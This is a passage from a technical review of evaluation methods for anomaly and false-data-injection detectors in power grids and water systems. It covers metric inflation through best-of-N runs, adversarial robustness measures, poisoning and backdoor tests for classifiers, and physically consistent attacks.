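The test also varied how many random attempts the imaginary researcher could make before reporting the best one. This imitates the common practice of training a model with several random seeds (the numbers that start its random choices) and publishing the best result.

| Measure | Median score of one random run | Fooled, one run | Fooled, best of 10 | Fooled, best of 41 |
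|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 0.68 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| VUS, ROC version | 0.60 | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| ROC area | 0.50 | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS, precision-recall version | 0.009 | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| Precision-recall area | 0.006 | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| PA%K, K = 20 | 0.05 | 1% | 4% | 7% |
| Range-based F1 | 0.009 | 1% | 3% | 6% |

None of these measures could be gamed with a single run. Affiliation F1 could be gamed by reporting the best of three runs, and the ROC-based measures by reporting the best of between nine and 11. At 41 runs, affiliation F1 was gamed more often than point adjustment, which was gamed on about 76% of the series.

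A simplified calculation explains the gap between the two kinds of area. Suppose a random score gives every reading in an attack the same value, at a random place in the ranking. The ROC area is 0.9 or more if the attack ranks in the top tenth. The chance of this is 10% on one run and 99% on the best of 41. A high precision-recall area is harder to reach by chance when attacks are rare. If the attack makes up 0.34% of the readings, the median in the archive, an area of 0.5 requires that no more than about 0.34% of normal readings rank above it. The chance of this is about 0.3% on one run and 13% on the best of 41. Real random scores vary within an attack, so the measured rates are lower, but the pattern is the same.

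Affiliation F1 can give high scores to badly timed alarms. Lyu also shifted correct detections in time and found that affiliation F1 stayed near its best value even when the alarm was off by four times the length of a typical anomaly. The ROC-based measures tolerated a shift of two lengths, and the other measures tolerated half a length.

On the series where random runs caught up with the best real detector on affiliation or the ROC-based measures, that detector typically scored between 0.97 and 1.00. A stronger detector could hardly have done better, so the random runs probably didn't catch up just because the six real detectors were mostly simple ones.

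The larger uncertainty is whether the results carry over to infrastructure. The archive and the five further benchmarks contain general time series, such as server metrics and spacecraft telemetry, and the preprint did not test SWaT or WADI. How far scores could be inflated also varied across the further benchmarks. On one set of server data, even 41 attempts rarely fooled any measure. On NAB, where anomalies make up about 10% of the readings, the precision-recall version of VUS was fooled on 25% of the series and range-based F1 on 35%. Attacks make up about 12% of SWaT, so precision-recall measures may offer less protection there than on the main archive.

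Lamberts and colleagues included in their SWaT comparison a detector that raised an alarm at random half the time. It beat two of the five published detectors on affiliation F1. This does not contradict the single-run result, because Lyu compared random runs only with the best real detector. But affiliation F1 is a poor guide for choosing between ordinary detectors, because it ranked random alarms above two of them.

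### Requirements that pull against each other

No replacement is generally accepted, partly because people want incompatible things from one number. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (Wagner, Nair and colleagues, 2025) defines nine requirements mathematically and checks them against 37 measures that work on alarms rather than anomaly scores. None of the measures met all nine. F1 over single readings and F1 with point adjustment each met three, and affiliation F1 met none.

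The clearest conflict is over near misses. One of the nine requirements is that the timing of a false alarm makes no difference, but affiliation measures are designed to give more credit to an alarm just outside an attack than to one far away. Which approach is right depends on how exact the labels are. Wagner and colleagues assume that labels are exact, which makes a near miss a false alarm. On SWaT, the effects of an attack can outlast it, so an alarm ten minutes after the labelled end may be a correct response. A measure that meets more of the requirements is therefore not necessarily better.

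Maximizing coverage of an attack conflicts with keeping the number of alarms low. Suppose one detector flags 300 readings of an attack in one unbroken alarm, and another flags 600 readings in five separate alarms. The second covers more of the attack but interrupts the operator five times instead of once. Wagner and colleagues therefore reward extra coverage only when it does not increase the number of alarms.

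Early detection conflicts with a strict rule against false alarms. Under one of the requirements, a detector that catches an attack in its first second but raises one false alarm elsewhere must rank below one that catches the attack only in its last second and raises none. An operator facing a fast attack would prefer the detector that catches it early, despite the false alarm.

Wagner and colleagues showed that the nine requirements are consistent by building a measure, LARM, that satisfies them all. In LARM, detected attacks add less than 1 point in total, however many there are, and each false alarm subtracts at least 2. A detector that catches 50 attacks out of 50 and raises one false alarm therefore scores below −1, while a detector that never raises an alarm scores 0. A second version, ALARM, has a setting for how many false alarms one detected attack is worth, with a default of two.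 That setting is more useful than the proof of consistency, because the evaluator must state a trade-off that is implicit in the formulas of the other measures.

### A fast attack on a grid and a slow attack on a tank

Suppose false commands to circuit breakers would make a grid unstable after ten seconds, and an automatic response takes four seconds, so the alarm has to come within six. In a test with 20 staged attacks, a detector that makes one decision a second catches 12 in time, catches six too late and misses two. Its recall over attacks is 0.90 if late detections count, but the number to report is 0.60, the share caught before the deadline. With only 20 attacks, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 39% to 78%.

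At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, random flags would catch only 0.6% of attacks within six seconds. False alarms are a bigger worry, because with a decision every second, the same rate would set off the automatic response about 86 times a day. The evaluator should therefore report the number of false alarms a day next to the 0.60.

Suppose an attacker freezes the level reading of a water tank while a pump keeps filling it. The tank has room for another 300 m³ and gains 50 m³ an hour, so it overflows after six hours. A worker needs an hour to get there and close the valve, which leaves five hours, or 300 readings at one a minute, to raise the alarm. With a false-positive rate of 1%, a detector that flags readings at random would meet this deadline 95% of the time, so a high share of attacks caught in time is, on its own, weak evidence that a detector works.

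The tank's deadline is long enough that the evaluator can wait for ten flagged readings in a row before counting an alarm. This delays detection by nine minutes but removes almost all isolated random flags. The same rule would make it impossible to catch the grid attack in time. False alarms in a real plant often come in clusters, so the evaluator still has to count those that pass the rule.

| | Fast grid attack | Slow attack on a tank |
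|---|---|---|
| Main measure | share of attacks flagged within six seconds | share of attacks with a lasting alarm within five hours |
| Timing | median and longest delay, with missed attacks listed separately | hours left before overflow at the first lasting alarm |
| False alarms | separate alarms per day | separate alarms per week, outside a recovery period fixed in advance |
| Coverage | not needed | share of the attack flagged after the first alarm |
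| Comparing models without a threshold | precision-recall area | precision-recall version of VUS, with its maximum buffer |

Point-adjusted F1 and affiliation F1 are unsuitable as the main result in either case. If training involves random choices, the evaluator should report the number of runs and the median and range of each measure over all of them.

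## Measuring what a model loses under attack

To measure the effect of an attack on the model itself, an evaluator runs the same test on the original inputs and on inputs that an attacker has altered, then compares the results using any of the scores described so far. The result depends heavily on how the evaluator builds the attack and reports the difference, and the most common mistakes make a model look more robust than it is.

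### Stating the loss

Suppose a detector classifies 100 attacked and 100 normal observations. It correctly flags 90 of the attacked ones and wrongly flags 10 of the normal ones. An attacker can then change each feature of the attacked observations by up to half a standard deviation (0.5σ), and the detector now misses 45 of the 90 attacked observations it had caught.

| Measure | Calculation | Using recall | Using macro-F1 |
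|---|---|---|---|
| Clean score | score on the original inputs | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Score under attack | score on the altered inputs | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Drop | clean score − score under attack | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Retention | score under attack / clean score | 0.50 | 0.73 |

The attack success rate is the share of correct answers that the attacker turns into wrong ones, here 45 out of 90, or 50%. If the evaluator also counts the ten attacked observations that the detector had missed before the attack, the rate rises to 55 out of 100, or 55%, so the evaluator has to state the denominator.

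The drop and the retention mean little without the clean score. A drop of 0.24 from 0.90 leaves a detector at 0.66, which is still somewhat useful, but the same drop from 0.74 leaves it at 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

In an early study, *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Cybersecurity Defences in Industrial Control Systems* (2020), Anthi, Williams and colleagues trained a random forest and a single decision tree on a random 60% of the MSU/ORNL data. On unaltered data, the models had F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.87, averaged across classes and weighted by class size. The researchers then used a method that finds and changes the most influential features in test data, and performance fell by 16 and 20 percentage points.

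If these are drops in F1, the random forest kept 83% of its clean score and the decision tree kept 77%. A constant predictor scored 0.58 on the same measure, so the random forest lost nearly half of its advantage over that baseline and the decision tree lost about two-thirds. The researchers built the attack without using the target models, so an attack designed for these models might have done more damage.

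### Distances, budgets and certificates

An evaluator can look for the smallest change that makes the model answer wrongly, instead of counting failures at a fixed budget. The size of this change varies between observations, so papers usually give the median. The evaluator can also repeat the test at several budgets and plot the score against the budget. If the attack finds the smallest change for every observation, the two methods give the same information, because the success rate at a budget of 0.5σ is the share of observations whose smallest change is 0.5σ or less. Real attacks often miss the smallest change, and the measured sizes are then too large.

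A certified radius is a distance within which someone has proved that no change to the input can alter the model's answer. Suppose a detector adds up 100 features, each measured in standard deviations (σ), and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit. If an attacked observation is 20 above the limit, the attacker has to lower the sum by 20 to remove the alarm. Lowering all 100 features by 0.2σ does this while keeping the largest change to any feature as small as possible, so the certified radius is 0.2σ.

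For a neural network, the proof is harder. The optimisation method described earlier for constraint violations can supply it if the network is small. Another method, randomised smoothing, replaces the model with a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input. If the noise has standard deviation s and a share p of the copies gets the winning label, no change shorter than

radius = s × Φ⁻¹(p)

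can alter the vote between two classes, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With s = 0.5σ and p = 0.95, the radius is 0.82σ. The evaluator only has a sample of noisy copies, so p should be a lower confidence limit. The unit also matters, because this radius is a Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attacker who changes 128 features equally stays within it only if each change is below about 0.07σ.

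An evaluator can summarise certified radii over a test set by reporting the share of observations that the model labels correctly and whose radius is at least the attack budget. This share is a lower bound on the model's accuracy under attack, while testing with any actual attack gives an upper bound. If the two are far apart, the true accuracy remains uncertain.

### Transfer from one model to another

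The transfer rate measures how often an attack that fools one model also fools another. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025), in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, define it as

transfer rate from A to B = (inputs that fool both A and B) / (inputs that fool A)

If 40 altered inputs fool model A, 60 fool model B and 30 fool both, the transfer rate is 0.75 from A to B (30 of 40) and 0.50 from B to A (30 of 60). The rate also needs a baseline, which is the target model's miss rate on the same attacks without alteration. If B already misses most of the unaltered attacks, the rate into B will be high even though nothing transferred.

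Chen and colleagues use the rate to design a moving-target defense, in which the operator keeps replacing the model. They train a pool of neural networks so that attacks transfer poorly between them, and the networks vote on whether a simulated grid's measurements contain stealthy false data injection. On the 14-bus grid, a pool of ten caught 94.2% of the injections that an attacker had altered to evade the original network. Recall rose above 99% when the operator also changed the reactance of some power lines, which made the attacker's knowledge of the grid outdated.

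Four conventional defenses caught none of the altered injections in the same study, but the comparison is uneven because the attacker could adapt to each of them, while the pool faced only injections built for the original network. The researchers justify this on the grounds that the operator would renew the pool before an attacker could learn it. Their attack also searches for the smallest change that fools the original network, and a slightly larger change would probably transfer better. The 94.2% was therefore measured against an attacker who had outdated information and left no margin for error.

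Chen and colleagues also report the size of the injection after the alterations divided by its size before. Without this ratio, an attack could count as successful because the attacker had shrunk the injection until it was harmless.

### Retention that ends at the chance floor

Islam and Shihavuddin attacked eight types of detector and found several ways these measures mislead. For most of the attacks, they reduced the 128 MSU/ORNL features to eight, and σ refers to these eight features. The table shows seven of the detectors. They attacked all seven with the same examples, transferred from a neural network with a budget of 0.5σ, and also attacked some with a white-box attack built against that detector.

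| Detector | Clean macro-F1 | Macro-F1 after transferred attack | Retention | Retention, own white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum kernel | 0.563 | 0.499 | 0.886 | 0.023 |
| Logistic regression | 0.514 | 0.431 | 0.838 | 0.214 |
| Classical kernel | 0.587 | 0.415 | 0.707 | 0.243 |
| Random forest | 0.616 | 0.367 | 0.596 | none run |
| LightGBM | 0.634 | 0.373 | 0.589 | none run |
| XGBoost | 0.620 | 0.340 | 0.548 | none run |
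| Neural network, class-weighted | 0.521 | 0.259 | 0.498 | 0.076 |

(A kernel detector labels an observation by its similarity to training examples. The quantum version computes the similarity with a quantum circuit, which the researchers simulated on an ordinary computer.)

These detectors are weak. Their clean scores ran from 0.47 to 0.63 across all eight types, and random guessing would score 0.50. The scores are a poor guide to how a good detector would perform, but they show clearly how a measure can go wrong.

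The quantum kernel has the highest retention in the table, 0.89, but its score after the attack is 0.499, no better than random guessing. Its retention is high because its score was already close to chance before the attack. A detector that fell from 0.95 to 0.65 would have a retention of only 0.68 but would be far more useful.

An evaluator can control for this by printing the score under attack next to the chance floor. They can also calculate the share of a model's clean lead over the floor that remains under attack, which is zero for the quantum kernel and 0.33 for the detector that fell to 0.65. This share becomes unstable when the clean score is close to the floor, as it is for logistic regression.

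The classical kernel's score fell to 0.415, the same as the constant predictor's, because the transferred attack made it label nearly every input an attack. An operator would soon notice a permanent alarm. A score near zero is more dangerous because the detector still gives varied answers, but most of them are wrong.

### Attacks built for the model

The ranking changes completely in the last column of the table, where Islam and Shihavuddin attacked the quantum kernel directly, using gradients calculated through the simulated quantum circuit. Its macro-F1 fell to 0.013, compared with about 0.52 under the transferred attack in the same run. The three detectors with the highest retention in the full comparison had faced only a transferred attack, so that ranking partly reflected which models the researchers had attacked directly.

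The control is to test every model with an attack designed for it, where one exists. Tree ensembles have no useful gradients, and although other researchers have designed attacks for them, the preprint does not include any. It does include black-box attacks with about 600 queries per observation, which cut the macro-F1 of XGBoost to 0.088, LightGBM to 0.103 and the random forest to 0.195. The retentions of 0.55 to 0.60 in the table are therefore loose upper limits.

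The 0.023 result depends on access to the model's gradients, which a real intruder is unlikely to have. The transferred attack may be closer to what an outsider could achieve. When the researchers built it on two better-fitted substitute models, the quantum kernel kept 0.74 and 0.70 of its clean score. But keeping the gradients secret would not be enough to protect the detector, because a black-box attack that needed only its output scores pushed it to a macro-F1 of 0.007. That attack used 600 queries per observation, which an operator might be able to prevent.

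A white-box attack can also be weak. The attack that reduced the quantum kernel's score to 0.013 was designed to make the kernel's answers as wrong as possible. Another white-box attack moved each observation away from the training examples that the detector relies on, and never brought the score below 0.441, even with four times the usual budget. The evaluator should try more than one attack objective and report the lowest score.

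### The worst budget up to the limit

A larger budget should never help the defender, because an attacker who may change each feature by 0.5σ may also change it by 0.1σ. Yet the classical kernel kept 0.685 of its clean score when its white-box attacker used the full 0.5σ and only 0.243 at 0.1σ. A separate run on 200 observations shows how the score of each kernel detector varied with the budget:

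| Budget | Classical kernel, macro-F1 | Quantum kernel, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.01σ | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| 0.05σ | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 0.1σ | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 0.3σ | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.5σ | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| 2σ | 0.42 | 0.18 |

At 0.1σ, the attack moves observations just across the boundary between the classes, and the classical-kernel detector mislabels most of them. At 0.5σ, the attack pushes them so far from the training examples that the detector finds almost no similarity to any of them and gives nearly every observation the same label. A constant label scores about 0.415, which is higher than the detector's score at 0.1σ.

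The safeguard is to test several budgets and report the lowest score at or below the limit. A score that rises with the budget also suggests that the attack is not working properly at the larger budgets. Even the lowest score can overstate the model's robustness, because an attacker can choose a different budget for each observation. In a test with whole files held out, choosing budgets this way lowered the classical kernel's score from 0.140 to 0.100.

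### A badly fitted substitute

Transferred attacks can also make models appear to differ when they do not. Islam and Shihavuddin tested attacks built on a neural network against a trainable quantum circuit, and attacks built on the circuit against the neural network. The circuit lost 0.268 of macro-F1 and the neural network lost 0.058. The ratio of 4.6 suggests that attacks transfer much better from the neural network to the circuit than in the other direction.

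The cause was a mistake in fitting the neural network. Attacks make up 71% of the data, and the software had no option to correct for this imbalance, so the network labelled 96.6% of observations as attacks. Its clean score was already below the chance floor, so an attack could lower it only a little. When the researchers refitted the network with balanced weights, its loss rose to 0.242, the quantum circuit's fell to 0.211, and the ratio dropped to 0.9. A second implementation gave a ratio of 1.0.

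Before using a substitute model, an evaluator should therefore check that its clean score is well above chance and that it was trained as carefully as the other models. It also helps to try more than one substitute. The ratio was 0.006 when the classical kernel replaced the neural network, so a ratio from one pair of models is not evidence about quantum and classical detectors in general.

### Restarts and random noise

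Some black-box attacks begin at a random point. HopSkipJump, a common one, starts from an input the model labels wrongly and moves it step by step towards the original while keeping the wrong label. The remaining distance is its estimate of the smallest successful perturbation. Over ten restarts, the median distance for the quantum kernel ranged from 0.57σ to 4.99σ. The averages for the other models were between 0.01σ and 0.88σ, so a single run could have placed the quantum kernel either among them or far above them.

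Evaluators can account for variation between runs by repeating the attack several times and reporting the spread. They should also look for the cause of the spread. The quantum kernel labelled 33 of the 100 test observations as normal, with a median distance of 0.02σ, and 67 as attacks, with a median of 6.45σ. An overall median falls between these two very different groups, so small changes can move it a long way. Reporting each group separately avoids this problem.

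Restarts matter for transferred attacks too, because an attacker can try again. When Islam and Shihavuddin took the worst case over ten restarts instead of the mean, LightGBM's retention fell from 0.58 to 0.40.

The evaluator should also report how often the attack found a starting point. For the classical kernel, HopSkipJump found one on only 24% of the observations, and its tiny median distance of 0.013σ applies only to those.

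More restarts won't help if an attack consistently misses the nearest wrong answer. To check for this, the researchers added random noise of 0.5σ to the same observations, which changed 45% of the quantum kernel's labels. Among the 67 observations labelled as attacks, noise changed the label of 28 in at least two of three trials. Each of these 28 therefore had a successful perturbation within 0.5σ, yet HopSkipJump reported a distance greater than 0.5σ for between 22 and 27 of them. It still did so for 18 to 22 when given about 10,900 queries instead of 600.

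The large distances probably arise because the quantum kernel's normal and attack regions alternate over short distances. HopSkipJump searches along a line by repeatedly halving it, so if the line crosses the boundary several times, the search may settle on a crossing far from the original input. Whatever the cause, the comparison with noise takes little computation and shows that the large distances were not evidence of robustness.

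### Why noise is not an attack test

Random noise can help reveal that an attack is too weak, but testing with noise is no substitute for testing with an attack. In the example of the detector that adds up 100 features, the attacked observation is 20 above the alarm limit. If noise raises or lowers each feature by 0.5σ at random, most of the changes cancel out. The sum typically shifts by about 5, and the alarm disappears in roughly one trial in 25,000. An attacker with the same budget lowers every feature by 0.5σ, which lowers the sum by 50, enough to clear the alarm. This shift is 10 times the typical shift from noise, and for a detector of this kind the ratio grows with the square root of the number of features.

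Claims of robustness in grid research often concern random or missing data. For example, in *Learning a Generalized Model for Substation Level Voltage Estimation in Distribution Networks*, Za'ter and Hodge (2025) describe their neural network for estimating voltages as robust to having few sensors. It stays accurate with readings from as little as 1% of the network. This is valuable to an operator with few sensors, but it is different from resistance to attack. The model's inputs include a flag that shows whether each voltage reading is available. A falsified reading would be flagged as available, and an attacker would choose the readings and values that do the most damage.

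The MSU/ORNL results show that noise tests and white-box attacks can give very different pictures of a model's robustness. When Islam and Shihavuddin added ordinary sensor noise, the quantum kernel's macro-F1 fell by 0.08, less than that of any tree ensemble (0.09 to 0.13) or the classical kernel (0.17). Someone who tested only with noise would have preferred the quantum kernel to the other four models, but a white-box attack against it reduced its macro-F1 to almost zero.

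The model's score under random noise of the same size as the attack is still worth reporting, because it shows whether the attack budget is reasonable. On the simulated grids, a black-box attack with a budget of 0.1σ cut the accurate detectors to a macro-F1 between 0.28 and 0.33, while random noise of the same size left them between 0.35 and 0.91. At 0.5σ, random noise alone made most of these detectors label everything an attack. A low score at that budget is therefore evidence of sensitivity to noise, and the attacker's skill may have contributed little.

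### Retention and recall can rank models differently

Retention usually describes a combined score such as macro-F1, so an operator who cares mainly about missed attacks could choose the wrong model by relying on it. Suppose two detectors each catch 80 of 100 attacks and flag 20 of 100 normal observations before an attacker alters the inputs:

| Detector under attack | Attacks caught | Normal observations flagged | Macro-F1 | Retention |
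|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| B | 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

B has the higher retention but misses 70 attacks. A catches nearly all of them, although its alarms are useless because it flags almost everything.

Islam and Shihavuddin found this pattern in practice. The transferred attack lowered the recall of their three tree ensembles by only 3 to 8 percentage points, but it made them flag 98% to 100% of normal observations. The eight detectors' rankings by retention and by recall under attack had a rank correlation of 0.10, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

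How a detector fails also depends on its threshold. In another test, the researchers used all 128 features and set each threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate on clean validation data. Under a transferred attack, the random forest raised almost no alarms, and its recall fell from 0.66 to 0.01. LightGBM, XGBoost and logistic regression instead flagged more than 90% of normal observations. With thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate, the random forest also flagged about 80% of normal observations. The evaluator should therefore keep the threshold set on clean data and report both recall and the false-positive rate under attack.

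### Which findings held on other data

The researchers repeated most of these checks on the gas-pipeline data and some of them on two simulated grids. They set criteria for most of the results in advance.

| Finding | MSU/ORNL | Gas pipeline | 14-bus grid | 118-bus grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum kernel: retention under transferred attack minus retention under own attack | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
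| Classical kernel: retention at full budget minus retention at worst budget | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Factor by which refitting the substitute changed the transfer ratio | 5.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Spread of black-box distance over restarts, relative to its mean | 0.41 | 0.12 | not tested | not tested |
| Labels changed by noise, quantum kernel relative to classical kernel | 1.9 | 1.0 | not tested | not tested |
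| Rank correlation of retention and recall | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.17 | −0.17 |

On the gas data, the researchers reproduced two findings, the need for an attack built for the model and the effect of the attack's objective. They reproduced the worst-budget and restart findings only in part, and did not reproduce the substitute or noise findings. On the simulated grids, they checked three findings (the attack built for the model, the worst budget and the substitute) and reproduced none in full. Only the mismatch between retention and recall appeared on all four datasets.

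The controls are still necessary. The substitute on the gas data was already well fitted, so refitting it could change little. On the simulated grids, even random noise at 0.5σ did severe damage, so a stronger attack could do little more. An evaluator cannot know whether a dataset has one of these problems without running the control.

The results may also depend on the weakness of the MSU/ORNL detectors, most of which benefited from the leak between training and test rows. Some evidence suggests that the vulnerability itself does not. A neural network that used all 128 features had a clean macro-F1 of 0.776 and kept only 0.119 of it under a white-box attack. When the researchers held out whole files, the quantum kernel again fell further under its own attack than the classical kernel did. The simulated-grid detectors that fell to between 0.28 and 0.33 had clean scores of at least 0.98, although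 the grid's bad-data test would have flagged those altered inputs.

### Poisoned training data

To measure poisoning, an evaluator trains the model once on clean data and once on poisoned data, then compares the two resulting models on the same clean test set. Plotting the score against the share of training data the attacker controls gives a curve like the one for evasion budgets. Each point on the curve should come from several training runs.

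Islam and Shihavuddin found that randomly flipping up to 20% of the training labels had little effect. The largest average change in macro-F1 was about 0.03, compared with a spread of 0.02 between training runs. This is weak evidence of resistance to poisoning, because the detectors' scores had little room to fall and random flips are equivalent to random noise.

An attacker would choose which labels to change. Suppose 50 of 1,000 training observations are replay attacks. Flipping 5% of all labels at random would change only two or three of these, but an attacker who flipped the same number could mark all 50 as normal. The detector might then miss every replay attack while its overall score barely changed, so the evaluator should report recall for each attack type after poisoning.

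Evaluating a backdoor requires two measurements. The first is the backdoored model's score on clean test data, which should be close to the clean model's score if the backdoor is well hidden. The second is the share of attacks that the backdoored model misses when the attacker adds the trigger pattern. The evaluator should also measure this share on the clean model, since the pattern may hide some attacks even without poisoning.

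## Restricting the test to attacks that physics allows

Most of the attacks in the last section used a perturbation budget, which permits any combination of changes within its limit. On a real grid, many of these combinations would set off the operator's bad-data test, and an intruder could not produce some of the others. To estimate how often attacks would succeed in practice, an evaluator has to exclude both kinds.

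### Why a budget made for images fits a grid badly

Researchers borrowed the perturbation budget from image recognition, where a pixel can take any value in a fixed range regardless of its neighbours. Zhang and colleagues note that power measurements, by contrast, are linked by the laws of power flow, change slowly because machines have inertia, and have a normal range that shifts with the season and the generation schedule. An attacker also rarely knows all the inputs, because the meters are spread over a wide area.

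The three-meter grid, with its alarm limit of 5 MW, shows the problem. Suppose the budget lets an attacker change each reading by up to 10 MW (the table gives the two line meters first, then the demand meter):

| Change to the readings (MW) | Within the budget? | Length of residual (MW) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0 | yes | 10.7 | alarm |
| 10, 10, 20 | no | 3.3 | no alarm |

The budget therefore includes an attack that the operator would notice and excludes one that the operator would miss.

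The size of a change is also a poor guide to the harm it does. The preprint *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment for Detection of Low-Magnitude False Data Injection* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes errors in the estimated state that barely affect any meter reading. An attacker can introduce a large error of this kind with changes to the readings about as small as ordinary meter noise.

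Other inputs cannot change by small amounts. A breaker is either open or closed, and a log counter rises in whole numbers. Islam and Shihavuddin acknowledge this problem with their attacks on the MSU/ORNL data, which alter eight combined features instead of the 128 original ones. At a budget of 0.5σ, such an attack moves 108 or 109 of the original features by more than 0.1σ on average. The test therefore assumes an attacker who can control and coordinate most of the sensors.

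### What counts as success

A stricter test counts an attack on a detector as successful only if it meets three conditions:

- the model gives the wrong answer;
- the bad-data test raises no alarm;
- the harm that the attacker intended still happens.

An attack altered to fool the model must still cause harm, a condition that is easy to forget. According to Zografopoulos and colleagues, attacks that fool the model more often generally keep less of the original injection. Running the altered readings through the state estimator shows whether they still cause harm, such as an overload that the operator would miss. This is safer than only comparing the injection's size before and after the alterations, because an injection can keep its size and still shift the wrong part of the grid.

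Suppose an evaluator takes 200 injections that a detector catches, each of which would hide an overloaded line, and alters them to evade the detector. The results might be:

| Requirement | Attacks that meet it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model fooled | 100 | 50% |
| Model fooled, no bad-data alarm | 40 | 20% |
| Model fooled, no bad-data alarm, overload still hidden | 15 | 7.5% |

The same experiment gives a success rate of 50% or 7.5%, depending on how success is defined. Dividing the 15 by the 100 attacks that fooled the model would give 15%, so the evaluator has to state the denominator here too.

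The 7.5% probably understates the threat, because this attacker tried only to fool the model. An attacker who searched only among injections that pass the bad-data test and hide the overload might fool the model 50 times out of 200, and all 50 would count. Building these conditions into the attack is therefore better than discarding failures afterwards.

The preprint *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) scores attacks on stealth and impact together. It measures stealth against ten learned detectors and conventional bad-data tests, and impact by the effect on a nonlinear state estimator. Its own attack had an average joint score of 18.69%, compared with 5.61% for the best competitor. The preprint argues that earlier attacks gained stealth by giving up impact, or the reverse. Readers cannot tell from a joint score whether an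 attack lacked stealth or impact, so a table of counts like the one above is more informative.

Zhang and colleagues add a time limit because an attacker has to finish computing the changes in time to use them. This limit could rule out some attacks that need hundreds of queries for each observation.

### The same test on a water tank

In a water system, conservation of mass links the readings. The tank in the earlier example has room for another 300 m³ and gains 50 m³ an hour while an attacker tries to hide the rise. Suppose a pump delivers 80 m³ an hour, customers draw 30 m³ an hour, and an alarm sounds if the reported gain differs from inflow minus outflow by more than 5 m³ an hour.

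| Readings the attacker changes | Inflow | Outflow | Reported gain | Mismatch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level, frozen | 80 | 30 | 0 | 50 | alarm |
| Level, slightly | 80 | 30 | 45 | 5 | no alarm, no overflow |
| Level, frozen, and outflow | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 | no alarm, tank overflows |

The slight change stays within the tolerance but gains the attacker nothing. If the operator's high-level warning is set to go off when 100 m³ of room is left, it comes 27 minutes late, which is still 93 minutes before the overflow. A worker needs only an hour to reach the valve.

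The attack that works requires control of both the level sensor and the outflow meter, so the evaluator has to decide whether an intruder could plausibly reach both. Falsifying the pump's status would be harder, because the pump can only be on or off, and if it were reported as off, the inflow would have to read zero and the level would have to fall by 30 m³ an hour.

### Attacks that the bad-data test catches

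Islam and Shihavuddin knew the equations behind every measurement on their simulated grids, so they could test for physical consistency. They set the bad-data test to a false-alarm rate of 1%. It flagged every row that they had perturbed without regard to physics, whatever the budget. This included rows with only random noise added, so poor attack design does not explain the result. A more likely reason is that the daily and weekly load cycle moves the readings much more than meter noise does, so a perturbation that is only a small fraction of this variation still looks like a faulty meter.

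They also built consistent attacks, in which they shifted the estimated state of the grid and recalculated every reading from it. The test flagged 1.2% of these rows on the 14-bus grid and none on the 118-bus grid, the same rates as for unaltered rows. The rates match because of how they built the attacks, so the result confirms that the simulation works but does not show how often a real intruder would evade the test.

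Zografopoulos and colleagues compare a simple gradient-based attack on an image classifier with the same attack on an FDI detector. As the perturbation grows, the image classifier soon fails while the picture still looks normal. The attack rarely succeeds against the FDI detector, and the residual passes the alarm limit before the success rate becomes high.

Transferred attacks are also weaker when they must be physically consistent. In Islam and Shihavuddin's tests at 0.5σ, consistent attacks built on gradient-based models no longer transferred to tree ensembles. At 0.1σ, they had between a fifth and a third of the effect of unconstrained attacks. This comparison is approximate, because σ refers to the grid's state for consistent attacks and to the detector's inputs for unconstrained ones. However, consistent attacks built on XGBoost still transferred to other tree models on the 118-bus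 grid.

### Feasible attacks that still work

A white-box attacker could still make accurate detectors fail while satisfying the power-flow equations. On clean data from the simulated grids, Islam and Shihavuddin's quantum kernel and neural network both had a macro-F1 of at least 0.988. Attacks of size 0.1σ that satisfied the equations cut this to about 0.25 for the quantum kernel and 0.30 for the neural network. Random changes of the same size that also satisfied the equations left the two detectors between 0.37 and 0.59, so part of the drop came from the attacker's choice of direction.

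The MSU/ORNL data come without a full model of the grid, so the researchers used a narrower check. Each relay reports voltages, currents and other values calculated from them, and the check tests whether these agree. It flagged every attacked row when the attack ignored how these values are related. The researchers then altered the readings of a single relay and recalculated the values that depend on them. The check flagged at most 0.8% of these rows, yet altering any one of the four relays was enough to push both kernel detectors, which are weak, below chance.

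Hoque and colleagues tested a random forest on the 14-bus grid with 1,200 normal snapshots and 1,200 stealthy injections. Their attack tries many errors to plant in the grid's state, keeps the one that the detector scores as least likely to be an attack, and searches around it for eight rounds. Every candidate has the form a = Hc, so none changes the residual. Macro-F1 fell from 0.97 to 0.33. A detector that labels everything as normal also scores 0.33 when half the data are attacks, so the forest probably missed nearly all the attacks.

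This result clearly meets the conditions about the model and the bad-data test, but it is doubtful that it meets the one about harm. The search limits how large the planted error can be but not how small, so it could have succeeded partly by making the error too small to matter.

A second version of the attack avoids this weakness. Hoque and colleagues left some lines without meters, fixed a meaningful error in one part of the state, and let the search adjust only the rest. The detector had a macro-F1 of 0.89 on clean data, but its recall fell to 0.26 under this attack. Retraining it on feasible injections, including successful evasions, raised recall under attack to 0.53 and lowered clean macro-F1 to 0.84. The retrained detector still missed almost half of the attacks even though it had trained on the same kind, so a new search method might lower its recall further.

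### The linear and the nonlinear grid

The main weakness of these two results is that both the measurements and the attacks come from the linear model, z = Hx + e. Control centres generally use a nonlinear model, which also includes voltage magnitudes and reactive power (power that flows back and forth without doing useful work).

One line is enough to show the difference. In the three-meter example, each degree of angle difference drives 10 MW through a line. If the line has no losses and the voltage is normal at both ends, the nonlinear equations for an angle difference θ are

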